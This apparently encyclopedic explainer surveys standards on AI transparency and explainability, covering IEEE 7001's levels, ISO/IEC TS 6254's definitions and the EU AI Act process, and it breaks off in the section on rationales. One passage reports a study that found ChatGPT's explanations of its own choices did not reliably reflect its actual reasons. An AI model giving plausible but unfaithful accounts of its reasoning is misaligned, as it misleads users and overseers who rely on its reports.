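# Technical standards for AI explainability and transparency

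## What technical standards are and who writes those on AI explainability

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets down agreed definitions, methods or requirements for a product, process or service. Standards specify the size of shipping containers and the layout of bank cards, for example. Most are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Over the past decade, standards bodies have also addressed whether people can find out what an AI system is and why it produces the outputs it does. Developers use these standards to plan their work. Auditors need them even more, because without agreed criteria they can offer only their opinion of a system.

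Most standards on AI explainability and transparency come from three sources. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that published IEEE 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems. ISO and IEC, two international federations of national standards bodies, jointly published ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability and ISO/IEC 12792 on the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, are drafting the EN 18229 series to support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

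### Five terms in plain words

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a loan. *Transparency*, in the everyday sense, means that people get the information they need. The bank tells applicants that a model scores them, what data it uses and how often it makes mistakes. *Explainability* means that people can understand the reasons for a decision. An applicant who is refused a loan can understand that her existing debts counted against her. The bank could provide either one without the other. For example, it could give her a hundred pages about the training data that don't help her understand why she was refused.

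*Interpretability* usually means that a person can understand how a model works by looking at the model itself. A scorecard is interpretable if it adds points for income, subtracts them for missed payments, and is short enough for a clerk to total by hand. A large neural network is not interpretable, even if the bank using it publishes every parameter. In a note to TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) say that millions of parameters do not usually amount to an intelligible account of how a model makes decisions.

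For a network like that, the bank may use a *post hoc explanation*, which an analyst builds by studying the model after its training. She might submit the same application fifty times, raising the income slightly each time, and report the income at which refusal changes to approval. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to identify the representations and computations inside the network. A researcher might find a group of internal units that become active whenever an applicant has missed payments, switch those units off, and see whether the refusals stop. Both are studying a trained model, but only the researcher examines its internal workings.

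The standards define transparency, explainability and interpretability differently. In the introduction to TS 6254, ISO/IEC admit that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency". For that document, they use explainability as the umbrella term, do not distinguish it from interpretability, and exclude transparency from it. IEEE 7001 defines transparency in its own way and uses explainability more narrowly. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim that a product is "explainable" unless the vendor names the standard.

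### How the three bodies reach agreement

All three make decisions by consensus, which in standards-setting means the absence of sustained opposition on important points, not unanimity. They differ in who can take part in those decisions.

At IEEE the participants are mostly individuals. A committee in one of the association's technical societies proposes a project, the standards board authorises it, and a working group of volunteers writes the draft. A separate balloting group then votes. Three quarters of its members must return a ballot, and three quarters of the votes must be in favour. People who vote against give their reasons, the working group answers them, and the balloting group votes again on the revised text. The process can be slow. According to IEEE (2022), the board authorised the 7001 project on 7 December 2016 and approved the finished standard on 8 December 2021, and IEEE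 published it on 4 March 2022. The intelligent transportation committee of the Vehicular Technology Society was responsible for the project, and the roboticist Alan Winfield chaired the working group, which fits a title about autonomous systems rather than AI models. The approval came a year before the release of ChatGPT. IEEE makes a standard inactive if nobody revises it within ten years, which for 7001 means by about the end of 2031.

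Countries vote in ISO and IEC through their national standards bodies. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) deals with AI. National bodies nominate experts to draft standards in working groups, then vote on the drafts. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, reports that SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 more in development in July 2026. It also reports that Luxembourg alone has 28 delegates on the national commission that follows the international and European committees.

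A full International Standard goes through an enquiry, in which every national body can comment and vote on the draft, and normally a final vote on the corrected text. Approval requires support from two thirds of the participating members who vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The public enquiry for ISO/IEC 12792 ended on 11 July 2024, according to the Slovenian listing of the ISO/IEC (2025) draft. The formal vote on its European adoption opened a year later, on 14 July 2025, and closed on 18 August. ISO/IEC (2025) published the standard that November.

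CEN and CENELEC also work through national bodies, and their joint AI committee is JTC 21. Their members come from 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. According to the cover of a current draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), members must give a finished European Standard the status of a national standard "without any alteration". ISO and IEC impose no such duty on their own members.

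JTC 21 adopts international standards from SC 42 and other bodies, and writes its own where European law needs something different, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. It adopted ISO/IEC 12792, which DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells as a German edition of EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025. The Lithuanian Standards Board's project page for *AI risk management* (2026), a companion to the 18229 series, shows the stages of a draft that JTC 21 wrote itself: drafting, a public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and submission to a formal vote.

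In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up this procedure, which *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also reduced the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned of damage to consensus. Their concern is reasonable, since a standard carries weight largely because many parties with different interests had the chance to object, and a shorter procedure gives them fewer chances. The procedure still includes a public enquiry, as the 2026 drafts show.

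Outsiders have also complained about openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes one such complaint. The complainant asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts on JTC 21 are, then took the matter to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how CEN and CENELEC develop AI standards, which include one on transparency.

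### Kinds of document

An *International Standard* has gone through the full ISO and IEC process, and a *European Standard* (EN) is its counterpart at CEN and CENELEC. A *Technical Specification* (TS) is for subjects where the techniques are still changing or full agreement is not yet possible. It needs a two-thirds vote in the responsible committee and skips the wider enquiry. TS 6254 is a Technical Specification, which suits a field where, according to its introduction, industry and academia are still exploring "emerging methods". Catalogue entries for TS 6254 can mislead because they show the status "International Standard published", a label ISO uses at that stage for every kind of document.

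A *Technical Report* (TR) provides only information. JTC 21 is preparing one to give an overview of its own AI Act standards. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will contain neither requirements nor guidance.

A *draft* has no force. The cover of the first part of EN 18229 warns that the text may change without notice and may not be referred to as a European Standard. Prefixes show how far a draft has got. "prEN" marks a European draft up to the public enquiry and "FprEN" one at the final vote; the ISO equivalents are DIS and FDIS. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two documents on the logging of AI systems. In the spring of 2026, the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached FDIS, while prEN 18229-1 had only reached enquiry.

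The part numbers of a draft standard can change along with its text. In an older data sheet from Portail Qualité, Part 1 of the 18229 series covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. Part 1 now covers only logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. An article from a year or two ago that cites "prEN 18229-1" on transparency refers to a draft that no longer exists in that form.

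### Requirements, guidance and what a certifier can use

In practice, the verbs in a document matter more than the kind of document it is. Drafters of standards use "shall" for a *requirement*, which an organisation must meet before it can claim conformity. They use "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility, both of which are called *guidance* here, and an organisation may ignore either and still conform. Suppose a clause reads, "The provider shall record the date of every model update." An assessor can ask for the record and fail a provider that doesn't have one. If the clause said "should" instead, a provider with no record could still conform.

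Nobody can issue a meaningful certificate of conformity with TS 6254, because its scope clause offers "guidance concerning the applicability" of explanation methods to the aims of different people. A company can truthfully say it followed the document, and a critic would have no clause to prove otherwise. IEEE 7001 is designed to make compliance assessable. IEEE describes its contents as "measurable, testable levels of transparency", which an assessor can use to determine how far a system complies.

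Standards also distinguish *normative* text, which contains the standard's provisions, from *informative* text, which only helps the reader. A normative clause may still contain only recommendations, worded with "should". TS 6254 has three annexes, all informative, on related concepts, the properties of methods, and concerns and limitations. A standard can also pull in another document through a *normative reference*, which makes some or all of that document's content binding on whoever claims conformity. A later standard or a contract can turn guidance into a requirement this way. One risk is that the referenced document may not be finished. The enquiry draft of prEN 18229-1 made normative references to three documents, on quality management, logging and risk management, that were all unfinished when the draft came out.

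### Who does the checking

*Conformity assessment* is checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. There are three types, depending on the checker's interest in the result. If the company that built a bank's loan model tests the model and signs a declaration, the assessment is first-party. If the bank sends its own staff to examine the model before buying it, the assessment is second-party. Third-party assessment is done by a body with no stake in the sale, and includes certification in the strict sense.

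An *auditor* gathers evidence and evaluates it against the criteria, and a *certifier* issues the statement that the requirements are met. One firm may do both jobs. All three forms depend equally on requirements that someone can check. An independent body is separate from the seller, but it cannot make a vague standard more precise, so an independent certificate against a standard that contains only guidance would mean as little as the maker's self-declaration.

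### Harmonised standards

In European law, a *harmonised standard* is a European Standard that CEN, CENELEC or a sister body writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the published standard against the law and, if satisfied, submits its reference for the Official Journal. The standard confers a *presumption of conformity* only after this step, which means authorities start by assuming that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Annex ZA sets out which requirements those are, so although it is formally only informative, it may be the most important part of the document for a company's lawyers.

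A company can ignore the standard and show compliance another way. Few will want to, because they would have to work out for themselves what a broadly worded legal duty requires and then persuade a regulator that they have met it. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

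The Commission's request shapes what such a standard can contain. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), which later requests replaced, listed ten topics. These included transparency and information for users, and human oversight, but explainability was not a separate topic. The draft called for "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. It also tied the standards to the state of the art, which, according to a footnote, need not include the latest research if that research is still experimental. This exception could apply to mechanistic interpretability, much of which is recent research.

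The standards are well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one that August. Partly because the standards were missing, the EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products. By the October update, one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It instead points their makers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

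### The main texts in December 2026

None of the three parts of EN 18229 is a finished standard. Part 1's latest recorded stage is the May 2026 enquiry. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the German enquiry on Part 3, leaving twelve weeks of the target quarter to deal with comments and publish. July's Luxembourg list showed Part 2, on transparency, as under development, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as containing requirements and guidance.

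Access to the standards also varies. IEEE gives away the PDF of 7001 through a free-standards programme. The ISO/IEC (2025) catalogue lists TS 6254 at 204 Swiss francs and 12792 at 181, with free samples of the opening pages. DIN sells even the European drafts, with prices starting at 90.50 euros for Part 1 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and 105.20 euros for Part 3.

| Text | Body | Kind of document | Date | Status, December 2026 | Requirements? | Full text free? |
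|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021, transparency of autonomous systems | IEEE | Standard | Approved December 2021, published March 2022 | Active | Yes, in testable levels | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, explainability and interpretability | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Technical Specification | September 2025 | Published | No, guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 12792:2025, transparency taxonomy | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42; also adopted as a European Standard | International Standard | November 2025 | Published | Specifies a taxonomy; its abstract states no duty to disclose | No |
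| prEN 18229-1, logging | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Draft European Standard | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Draft; enquiry is the latest recorded stage | Yes, with guidance | No |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Draft European Standard | Listed July 2026 | Draft, in development; enquiry dates unconfirmed | Yes, with guidance | No free edition listed |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Draft European Standard | German edition of the draft, August 2026 | Draft; German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 | Not stated in the DIN listing | No |

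## IEEE 7001: transparency as features an assessor can check

No instrument measures how transparent a system is, so IEEE 7001 lists features that help people find out what the system is doing and why, such as a user manual, a data recorder or a function that answers questions. An assessor checks whether the system has them.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the thinking behind the standard, which to their knowledge was the first attempt at a transparency standard. The thirteen authors, led by the chair of the working group, did not write on IEEE's behalf. They describe the draft, P7001, and cite its June 2020 version. The final text, which IEEE approved less than five months after their paper appeared, differs from the draft in places.

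### From an ethical principle to a definition

The standard grew out of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of reports on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. The reports came from an initiative launched in 2016 by the IEEE Standards Association, the arm of IEEE that publishes standards. More than 700 experts contributed to them, according to the association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. One of the reports' eight general principles is that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable". IEEE set up the standard's working group in direct response to a recommendation in the same part of the reports. Winfield had also led the work on the general principles, according to UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*.

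An assessor cannot check a principle like that, and other organisations' guidelines were no more precise. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle. But definitions varied: the European Commission's expert group combined traceability, explainability and communication, while the OECD treated transparency as a means of understanding and challenging a system's outcomes. The working group doubted that a universally accepted definition was possible, so it wrote one for use only within the standard.

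In P7001, transparency means that a stakeholder receives information from an autonomous system or its designers. The information must be honest and "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", so a bank's brochure about its values would not make its loan model more transparent. It must also come "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder" and at a suitable level of abstraction. A log file might meet that condition for an engineer but not for a loan applicant. Printed manuals and records of development decisions also count, since the information can come from designers.

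Explainability is narrower than transparency. P7001 defines it as the extent to which a system's "internal state and decision-making processes" are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Source code that an engineer can read makes a robot much more transparent but no more explainable, because non-experts can't understand it.

The term "autonomous systems" in the title covers anything that can make decisions itself in response to some input, including chatbots, medical diagnosis systems and loan recommenders as well as robots. The published scope includes systems that use machine learning, together with their training data. It emphasizes systems that could cause physical, psychological, economic, reputational or other harm, and excludes the transparency of one machine to another.

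### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

The owner of a robot and the engineer who repairs it need to know different things, so P7001 has a separate scale for each of five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Designers, manufacturers and operators apply the standard for the benefit of these groups.

Each scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the maximum achievable. Each level above 0 describes a property, and the assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has it. Winfield and colleagues describe the choice of five levels as a compromise between having reasonably fine steps and making neighbouring levels noticeably different.

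The working group chose to push designers beyond the good practice of the day. If the standard had only described that practice, most well-designed systems would have scored highly. Level 1 generally covers what a well-designed system already had in 2021 or could easily add. Level 2 and above go further, and some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research. The group tried to anticipate near-term advances such as explanation methods for machine learning, but did not consider artificial general intelligence or machine consciousness.

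The paper gives short versions of the levels for users and accident investigators, as they apply to robots. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the user levels in the published standard, which apply to all autonomous systems.

| Level | End users, draft (robots) | End users, published standard | Accident investigators, draft (robots) |
|---|---|---|---|
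| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | General information on how the system works, including its data where relevant | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
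| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in text or speech | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | As level 2, but the log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

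The draft's table uses "should" for most of these levels. In the published text, IEEE describes them as requirements that "shall be met" before a system can claim a given level, though no level is compulsory in itself.

### Users and accident investigators

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the user levels with a care robot. A manual tells an elderly owner in general terms what the robot does. At level 3 she can ask about something it has just done, and at level 4 she can ask what it would do if she fell or forgot to take her medicine. The answers help her predict the robot's behaviour and judge how far to rely on it.

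In the draft, the user levels are not cumulative. A designer may offer the interactive guide of level 2 with or without the manual of level 1, so an assessor records every level met for this group, not just the highest. A robot with a "why" function but no manual or interactive guide would meet only level 3, which is not obviously better for its owner than meeting levels 1 and 2.

The authors considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics, although methods were emerging. They also pointed out that SHRDLU, a 1972 language program that moved simulated blocks, could already answer questions of this kind. Its programmer had written its goals and steps as explicit rules, so it could look up the goal behind any move, whereas a neural network has no such rules to look up.

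IEEE 7001 models its levels for accident investigators on the aircraft flight recorder, and each level adds to the ones below it. The standard goes further than a basic recorder because, according to the IEEE Standards Association, the recorders fitted to driverless cars showed what had gone wrong but not why. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a nurse in a hospital corridor. At level 1, investigators can watch a recording of the scene. At level 2, they can check the log to see whether the robot's sensors detected her and whether it braked. At level 3, they can also see that it had decided to overtake her, and at level 4, that it did so because it had classified her as standing still.

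Level 2 was not very difficult technically in 2021. Level 3 was harder, because no logging standard existed for robots in general. The car industry had a closed one for its event data recorders, and IEEE was developing another. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published, for discussion, a first draft of an open standard for a device or software module that securely records a social robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. They planned further drafts. The draft covers roughly what level 3 needs, but it probably does not qualify as an "existing" standard.

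Level 4 requires access to processes inside the robot's control system that its programming interface would not normally expose. If the robot's planner uses explicit goals, the engineer can log each goal as the robot adopts it. If the robot uses a neural network, someone would first have to extract the reason for an action from the network's internal activity, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do.

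### Certifiers, the public and lawyers

Safety certifiers need more evidence for a car's autopilot than for a music recommender, because a fault in the autopilot can kill someone. They look for *verification*, which shows that the designers built the system correctly, and *validation*, which shows that it is the right system for its purpose. At the lowest level, the draft requires documents on how the designers verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification. The paper's worked examples place descriptions of the system and its validation at level 2 and a simulation of the robot at level 3. Higher levels may require source code and everything else a certifier needs to repeat the tests, such as metrics and benchmarks. For systems that learn, that includes the origin and contents of the training data.

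A company could hand over all of this for a neural network and still not know why the network produces a particular output. The certifier could confirm that the system performs as described, which is often what safety certification needs. But a system can score high on transparency for certifiers even if nobody can explain its individual decisions.

Level 1 for the public comes from the "Turing Red Flag" law proposed by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. People should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Further levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since a robot's cameras may well record bystanders.

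The scale for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly covers evidence of how the maker runs its business, such as certified quality management, an assessment of ethical risks, and audit trails. These experts can also use whatever the other groups receive, and above all they need to interpret the findings of accident investigators.

It is hard to tell which of the standard's stakeholder groups covers the person a decision is about. Winikoff and colleagues describe an example from an appendix to the published standard in which clinicians are the end users of a medical diagnosis system. The patient is presumably a member of the public, like an applicant whom a bank's model has turned down. If so, under the levels described for that group, she would learn that a machine was involved and what data it keeps, but she would not get the answer to "why?" that the standard provides for the clinician.

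### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

The standard has two main uses. In a *System Transparency Assessment*, an assessor scores an existing system. In a *System Transparency Specification*, a designer decides which levels a planned system should reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with an invented product.

RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear that holds conversations through a chatbot, recognises faces with the cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment by Winfield and Katie Winkle had found physical hazards, such as tripping over the toy, and psychological ones. A child might become addicted to RoboTED or come to believe that it cares for them, and both child and parents might trust it too much. The assessment also led to design changes. Robohub's *RoboTed* gives the example of a new function, "RoboTed needs to sleep now", which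 would presumably limit how long a child plays.

The risk assessment also found that RoboTED had no data logger, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the designers have since added one. Without it, RoboTED would score 0 for transparency to investigators.

The second product comes from nextVac, a maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. It first visits these places and talks to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. Then it writes a transparency specification, drafts a first product design and assesses the design's ethical risks. It repeats the process until the product is feasible and deals with those risks.

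| Group | RoboTED: assessed levels and evidence | nextVac: required levels and features |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2: manual for parents covering risks, hacking and personal data; online visual guide for parents and children | 1 and 2: manual on use and maintenance; online visual guide for operators and facilities managers |
| Public and bystanders | 1: announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds signal its activity; visible cues mark its sensors; public information on stored data |
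| Safety certifiers | 2: safety certificate for electric toys; descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: safety certificate; the same descriptions; a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2: data logger | 3: data logger that also records high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: ethical risk assessment available | 4: certified quality management, ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all of these |

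The specification also explains why it omits higher levels of transparency. nextVac doesn't need "why" or "what if" functions, because it has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. It doesn't log the reasons for its decisions either, because its behaviours are limited and it doesn't learn. The paper considers this a useful part of the exercise, because a designer who skips a level has to justify the omission.

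A real nextVac could have written down one of these requirements in 2021 but would have struggled to meet it. Level 3 for investigators requires the logger to follow an existing open or industry standard, and according to the paper itself, robots in general had none. The specification mentions only the recording of high-level decisions.

nextVac's best score is its 4 for lawyers, and it owes that score to the company's procedures. A competitor with the same paperwork and a far more opaque robot would also get a 4. This is legitimate under the P7001 definition, which includes information from designers, but it means that nobody should read the five numbers as five measurements of the same thing.

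### Why a manual is enough to comply

A system complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. For users, level 1 requires a manual, which the authors expect practically every robot on the market to have. Nearly all robots could therefore claim compliance without any change.

The rule is lenient because the standard covers everything from toys to driverless cars, and the working group could not set one adequate level for all of them. The minimum may be enough for a harmless and tightly limited use. The five scales are also independent, so a good score for certifiers does not imply a good score for users. Winfield and colleagues leave the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment, for which they recommend the British standard BS 8611, and they expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels. Their only general judgment is that a system below level 1 on every scale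 is unlikely to be transparent enough.

The word "compliant" conveys little. If each of the five groups used the whole scale, with six possible scores, and an assessor recorded only the highest level for each group, there would be 7,776 possible results. All except five zeros would count as compliant.

The authors call a bare statement that a system complies "misleading" and say the correct description is the full assessment, with a level and its evidence for every group. This profile is therefore more useful than a claim of compliance. A hospital buying robots would do better to write "level 4 for accident investigators" into its contract than to ask for compliance with the standard, because a supplier could meet that requirement with a booklet.

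### The limits its authors concede

Neural networks were the hardest case for the working group. Its members were unsure what they could reasonably require in such a young field, and many people wanted to use networks that nobody could explain well. Winfield and colleagues ask, without answering, whether something is transparent if a person can inspect all of its parts and still not understand the behaviour that emerges from them. They suggest that networks are more of a problem for explainability than for transparency in general. This follows from their definitions, because a company can disclose a network's design, data and test results to experts without being able to tell a layperson why the network did something.

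Members also disagreed over raw records and interpreted ones. A log of sensor readings is close to what happened, but few people can make sense of it. An explanation is easier to understand, but the system that generates it may introduce errors or bias when selecting and interpreting the facts. The draft deals with this partly by giving investigators logs and, at the top level, tools for viewing them, while users get answers in plain language. Users therefore depend most on the system's own interpretation, even though they are the least able to check it.

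Better explanations can also do harm. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists with explanation tools became over-confident in a model. Transparency can also conflict with security, where secrecy is often a first line of defence, and with privacy. RoboTED's explanations of its behaviour might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. In another of the draft's scenarios, a medical decision support system, transparency about privacy means someone can verify that the system encrypts patient data and restricts who sees it.

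The group sometimes could not foresee why people would want transparency, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. The standard also gives designers no detailed advice on how to build the features. Several of the higher levels called for techniques that were not ready, including ways to answer "why" and "what if" questions for non-experts and ways to thoroughly verify systems that learn.

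The authors argue that assessing a system that learns is valuable "even–and especially–if" the assessment exposes gaps. This is reasonable, because a buyer who sees that a driverless car logs its decisions but not the reasons for them has learned something important, whether or not anyone yet knows how to log the reasons. But this holds only if assessors publish low scores as well as high ones, and the compliance rule gives a company no incentive to do that.

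### What critics find missing

Winikoff and colleagues offer the most detailed criticism. They accept the method and use it to propose their own scoresheet, but they find 7001 "fairly limited" on explainability. Their main objection concerns *veracity*, whether an explanation corresponds to the system's actual reasoning. In the published assessment of the medical example, clinicians can get interactive information about how the system works and can ask "why?" and "what if?", which covers levels 1 to 4. The assessment omits how the system derives its answers to these questions and how anyone could know that they are the real reasons.

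This objection has become more serious since 2021, when a working "why" function was still a research problem. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a three-day itinerary in Wellington, New Zealand, and then questioned it about its choices. They had expected it to do rather badly, but it did quite well at giving several types of explanation. However, they found no information about any measures to make those explanations reflect the actual reasons, and concluded that nobody could rely on them. For example, when asked why it had not recommended a particular gelato café, ChatGPT listed four reasons to go there but did not explain why it had left the café out.

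A teddy bear with a modern language model inside could answer every "why did you just do that?" from a child. If an assessor checks only that this function exists, the toy reaches level 3. She could object that the definition requires honest information, but she would then need some way to show that the answers were false, which she can't do just by checking that the feature is present. The honesty requirement doesn't quite cover the problem either, because a designer may sincerely but wrongly believe that the toy reports its real reasons.

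Winikoff and colleagues' other cases include a robot that serves coffee. It plans its actions explicitly and logs what it did and why, so they regard explanations based on the log as reliable, but its developers have to assemble each explanation by hand. By the draft's levels, the robot would do well on log content for accident investigators but would have no "why" function for its users. ChatGPT would have a "why" function for its users but would do poorly on log content for investigators.

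Winikoff and colleagues consider an explanation reliable if the system generates it directly from the module that made the decision or from a log of what the system did and the factors it considered. The two scales could make up for each other's weaknesses if designers had to build the user's level 3 answers from the investigator's level 4 log, because an assessor could then compare the two. The draft doesn't link them because it treats every group's requirements as independent. Winikoff and colleagues also propose a check that needs no log. The assessor looks for two situations in which the system behaves differently, then sees whether its explanation in one of them mentions only features that both situations share. If so, the explanation has left out whatever made the difference.

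They also list types of question that 7001 omits. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused her application *rather than* offering a smaller loan, what she would have to change to be approved, or which changes would make no difference. She could find out some of this with the "what if" function of level 4, but only by trying one case after another. Their scoresheet also records whether explanations include an indication of confidence and how far they apply beyond the case in question.

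Winikoff and colleagues also reject the five groups, citing interviews in which Robert Hoffman and colleagues found that people take on different roles at different times, including roles that are not their own. They do not require a data recorder, because a system can provide explanations without one. On this point 7001 seems better designed for its purpose, since an investigator may arrive after the robot has been destroyed or updated and can no longer get an explanation from it. Winikoff and colleagues' own scoresheet has had little testing, and only they had used it when they published it.

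### Use since publication

Published 7001 assessments of real systems are hard to find, and both worked examples in the 2021 paper are fictional. Winfield later helped assess a real robot with McGinn, Scott and colleagues. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot* combined BS 8611 with a planning tool called the ethics canvas, and its abstract does not mention 7001. Companies may use the standard internally without publishing the results. The IEEE Standards Association presents 7001 as a complement to its certification programme, CertifAIEd.

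The working group wrote 7001 as an "umbrella" standard, hoping others would derive more precise versions, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for fields such as driverless cars and healthcare. Winfield and colleagues list the development of these versions as one indicator of success. In December 2025 IEEE listed no active projects for the working group and no other standards from it, and IEEE's entry in the American National Standards Institute's web shop shows no amendments or corrections.

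## ISO/IEC TS 6254: explainability as comprehension by a given audience

Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, an AI system is explainable if a given group of people can understand the reasons for its behaviour. A system can therefore be explainable to the engineers who built it but not to the customers affected by its decisions. An assessor using IEEE 7001 checks whether a robot has a "why" function, whereas someone using TS 6254 has to ask who will receive the answers and whether those people can understand them.

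ISO and IEC had covered explainability before, but only as one topic in a wider report, TR 24028 of May 2020. According to *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), that report considers explainability as a way to reduce the vulnerabilities of AI systems. Work on a separate document began in February 2021, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, so the project took about four and a half years.

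The free sample of the finished document contains all thirty definitions, the overview in clause 5 and the start of clause 6, on stakeholders. For the rest, only the table of contents is free, and it lists the topics covered but not what ISO and IEC advise.

### From a decision to its causes

Suppose Nadia applies for a loan at a bank that scores applicants with a model whose weights were learned from past loans. The model starts at 100 points. It subtracts one point for each percent of income spent on debt payments and 15 for each payment missed in the past two years, then adds two for each year in the current job. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. Nadia spends 45% of her income on debt payments, has missed one payment in the past two years and has had her job for three years. Her score is 100 − 45 − 15 + 6 = 46, so the bank refuses the loan.

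This model is simple so that readers can see what it actually did and judge explanations of it. Most real models are much harder to follow. ISO/IEC define seven terms for how a system gets from an application to a refusal.

| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | In Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the system produces to fulfil its task, given an input | Refusal |
| Outcome | An option the system considers, or candidate decision | Approval or refusal |
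| Output | Anything the system returns, including information that accompanies the decision | The refusal, her score and any explanation |
| Decision process | The steps and criteria by which the system analyses the input and chooses among outcomes | The sum and the 60-point threshold |
| Behaviour | Any observable effect of the decision process, including patterns across many decisions | Her refusal; the refusal rate for people with missed payments |
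| Factor | Something that the process takes into account and that can affect the decision | Debts, missed payments, time in job |
| Cause | Any circumstance that can lead to a decision | Debts at 45% of income; one missed payment; the threshold of 60 |

A cause can be the value or absence of a factor, its interaction with other factors, or a step in the process. The bank's threshold is as much a cause of the refusal as Nadia's debts, since she would have got the loan if the threshold had been 45. A letter that mentions only her finances leaves out the causes that the bank controls.

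The vocabulary also covers chatbots and image generators, because a decision can be a sentence or an image.

### Rationales and justifications

A *rationale* is information, or an analysis of information, that the system bases its decisions on. For a single decision, it identifies one or more causes that affected the process. "You lost 45 points for your debts and 15 for a missed payment" is a rationale for Nadia's refusal. "Your missed payment counted against you" is also a rationale because it identifies one real cause, even though she lost three times as many points for her debts.

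A *justification* is information that is enough to choose a decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the bank's written lending policy rules out loans to people who spend more than 60% of their income on debts and rent together. Nadia spends 20% on rent, which brings her total to 65%. A loan officer could refuse her for that reason alone. But the model has no data on rent, so the rent argument is a justification and not a rationale.

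The two categories overlap. Nadia's full score calculation is both a rationale and a justification, because the model used it and it is enough to determine the decision. The remark about her missed payment is only a rationale, since the bank lends to some people who have missed one.

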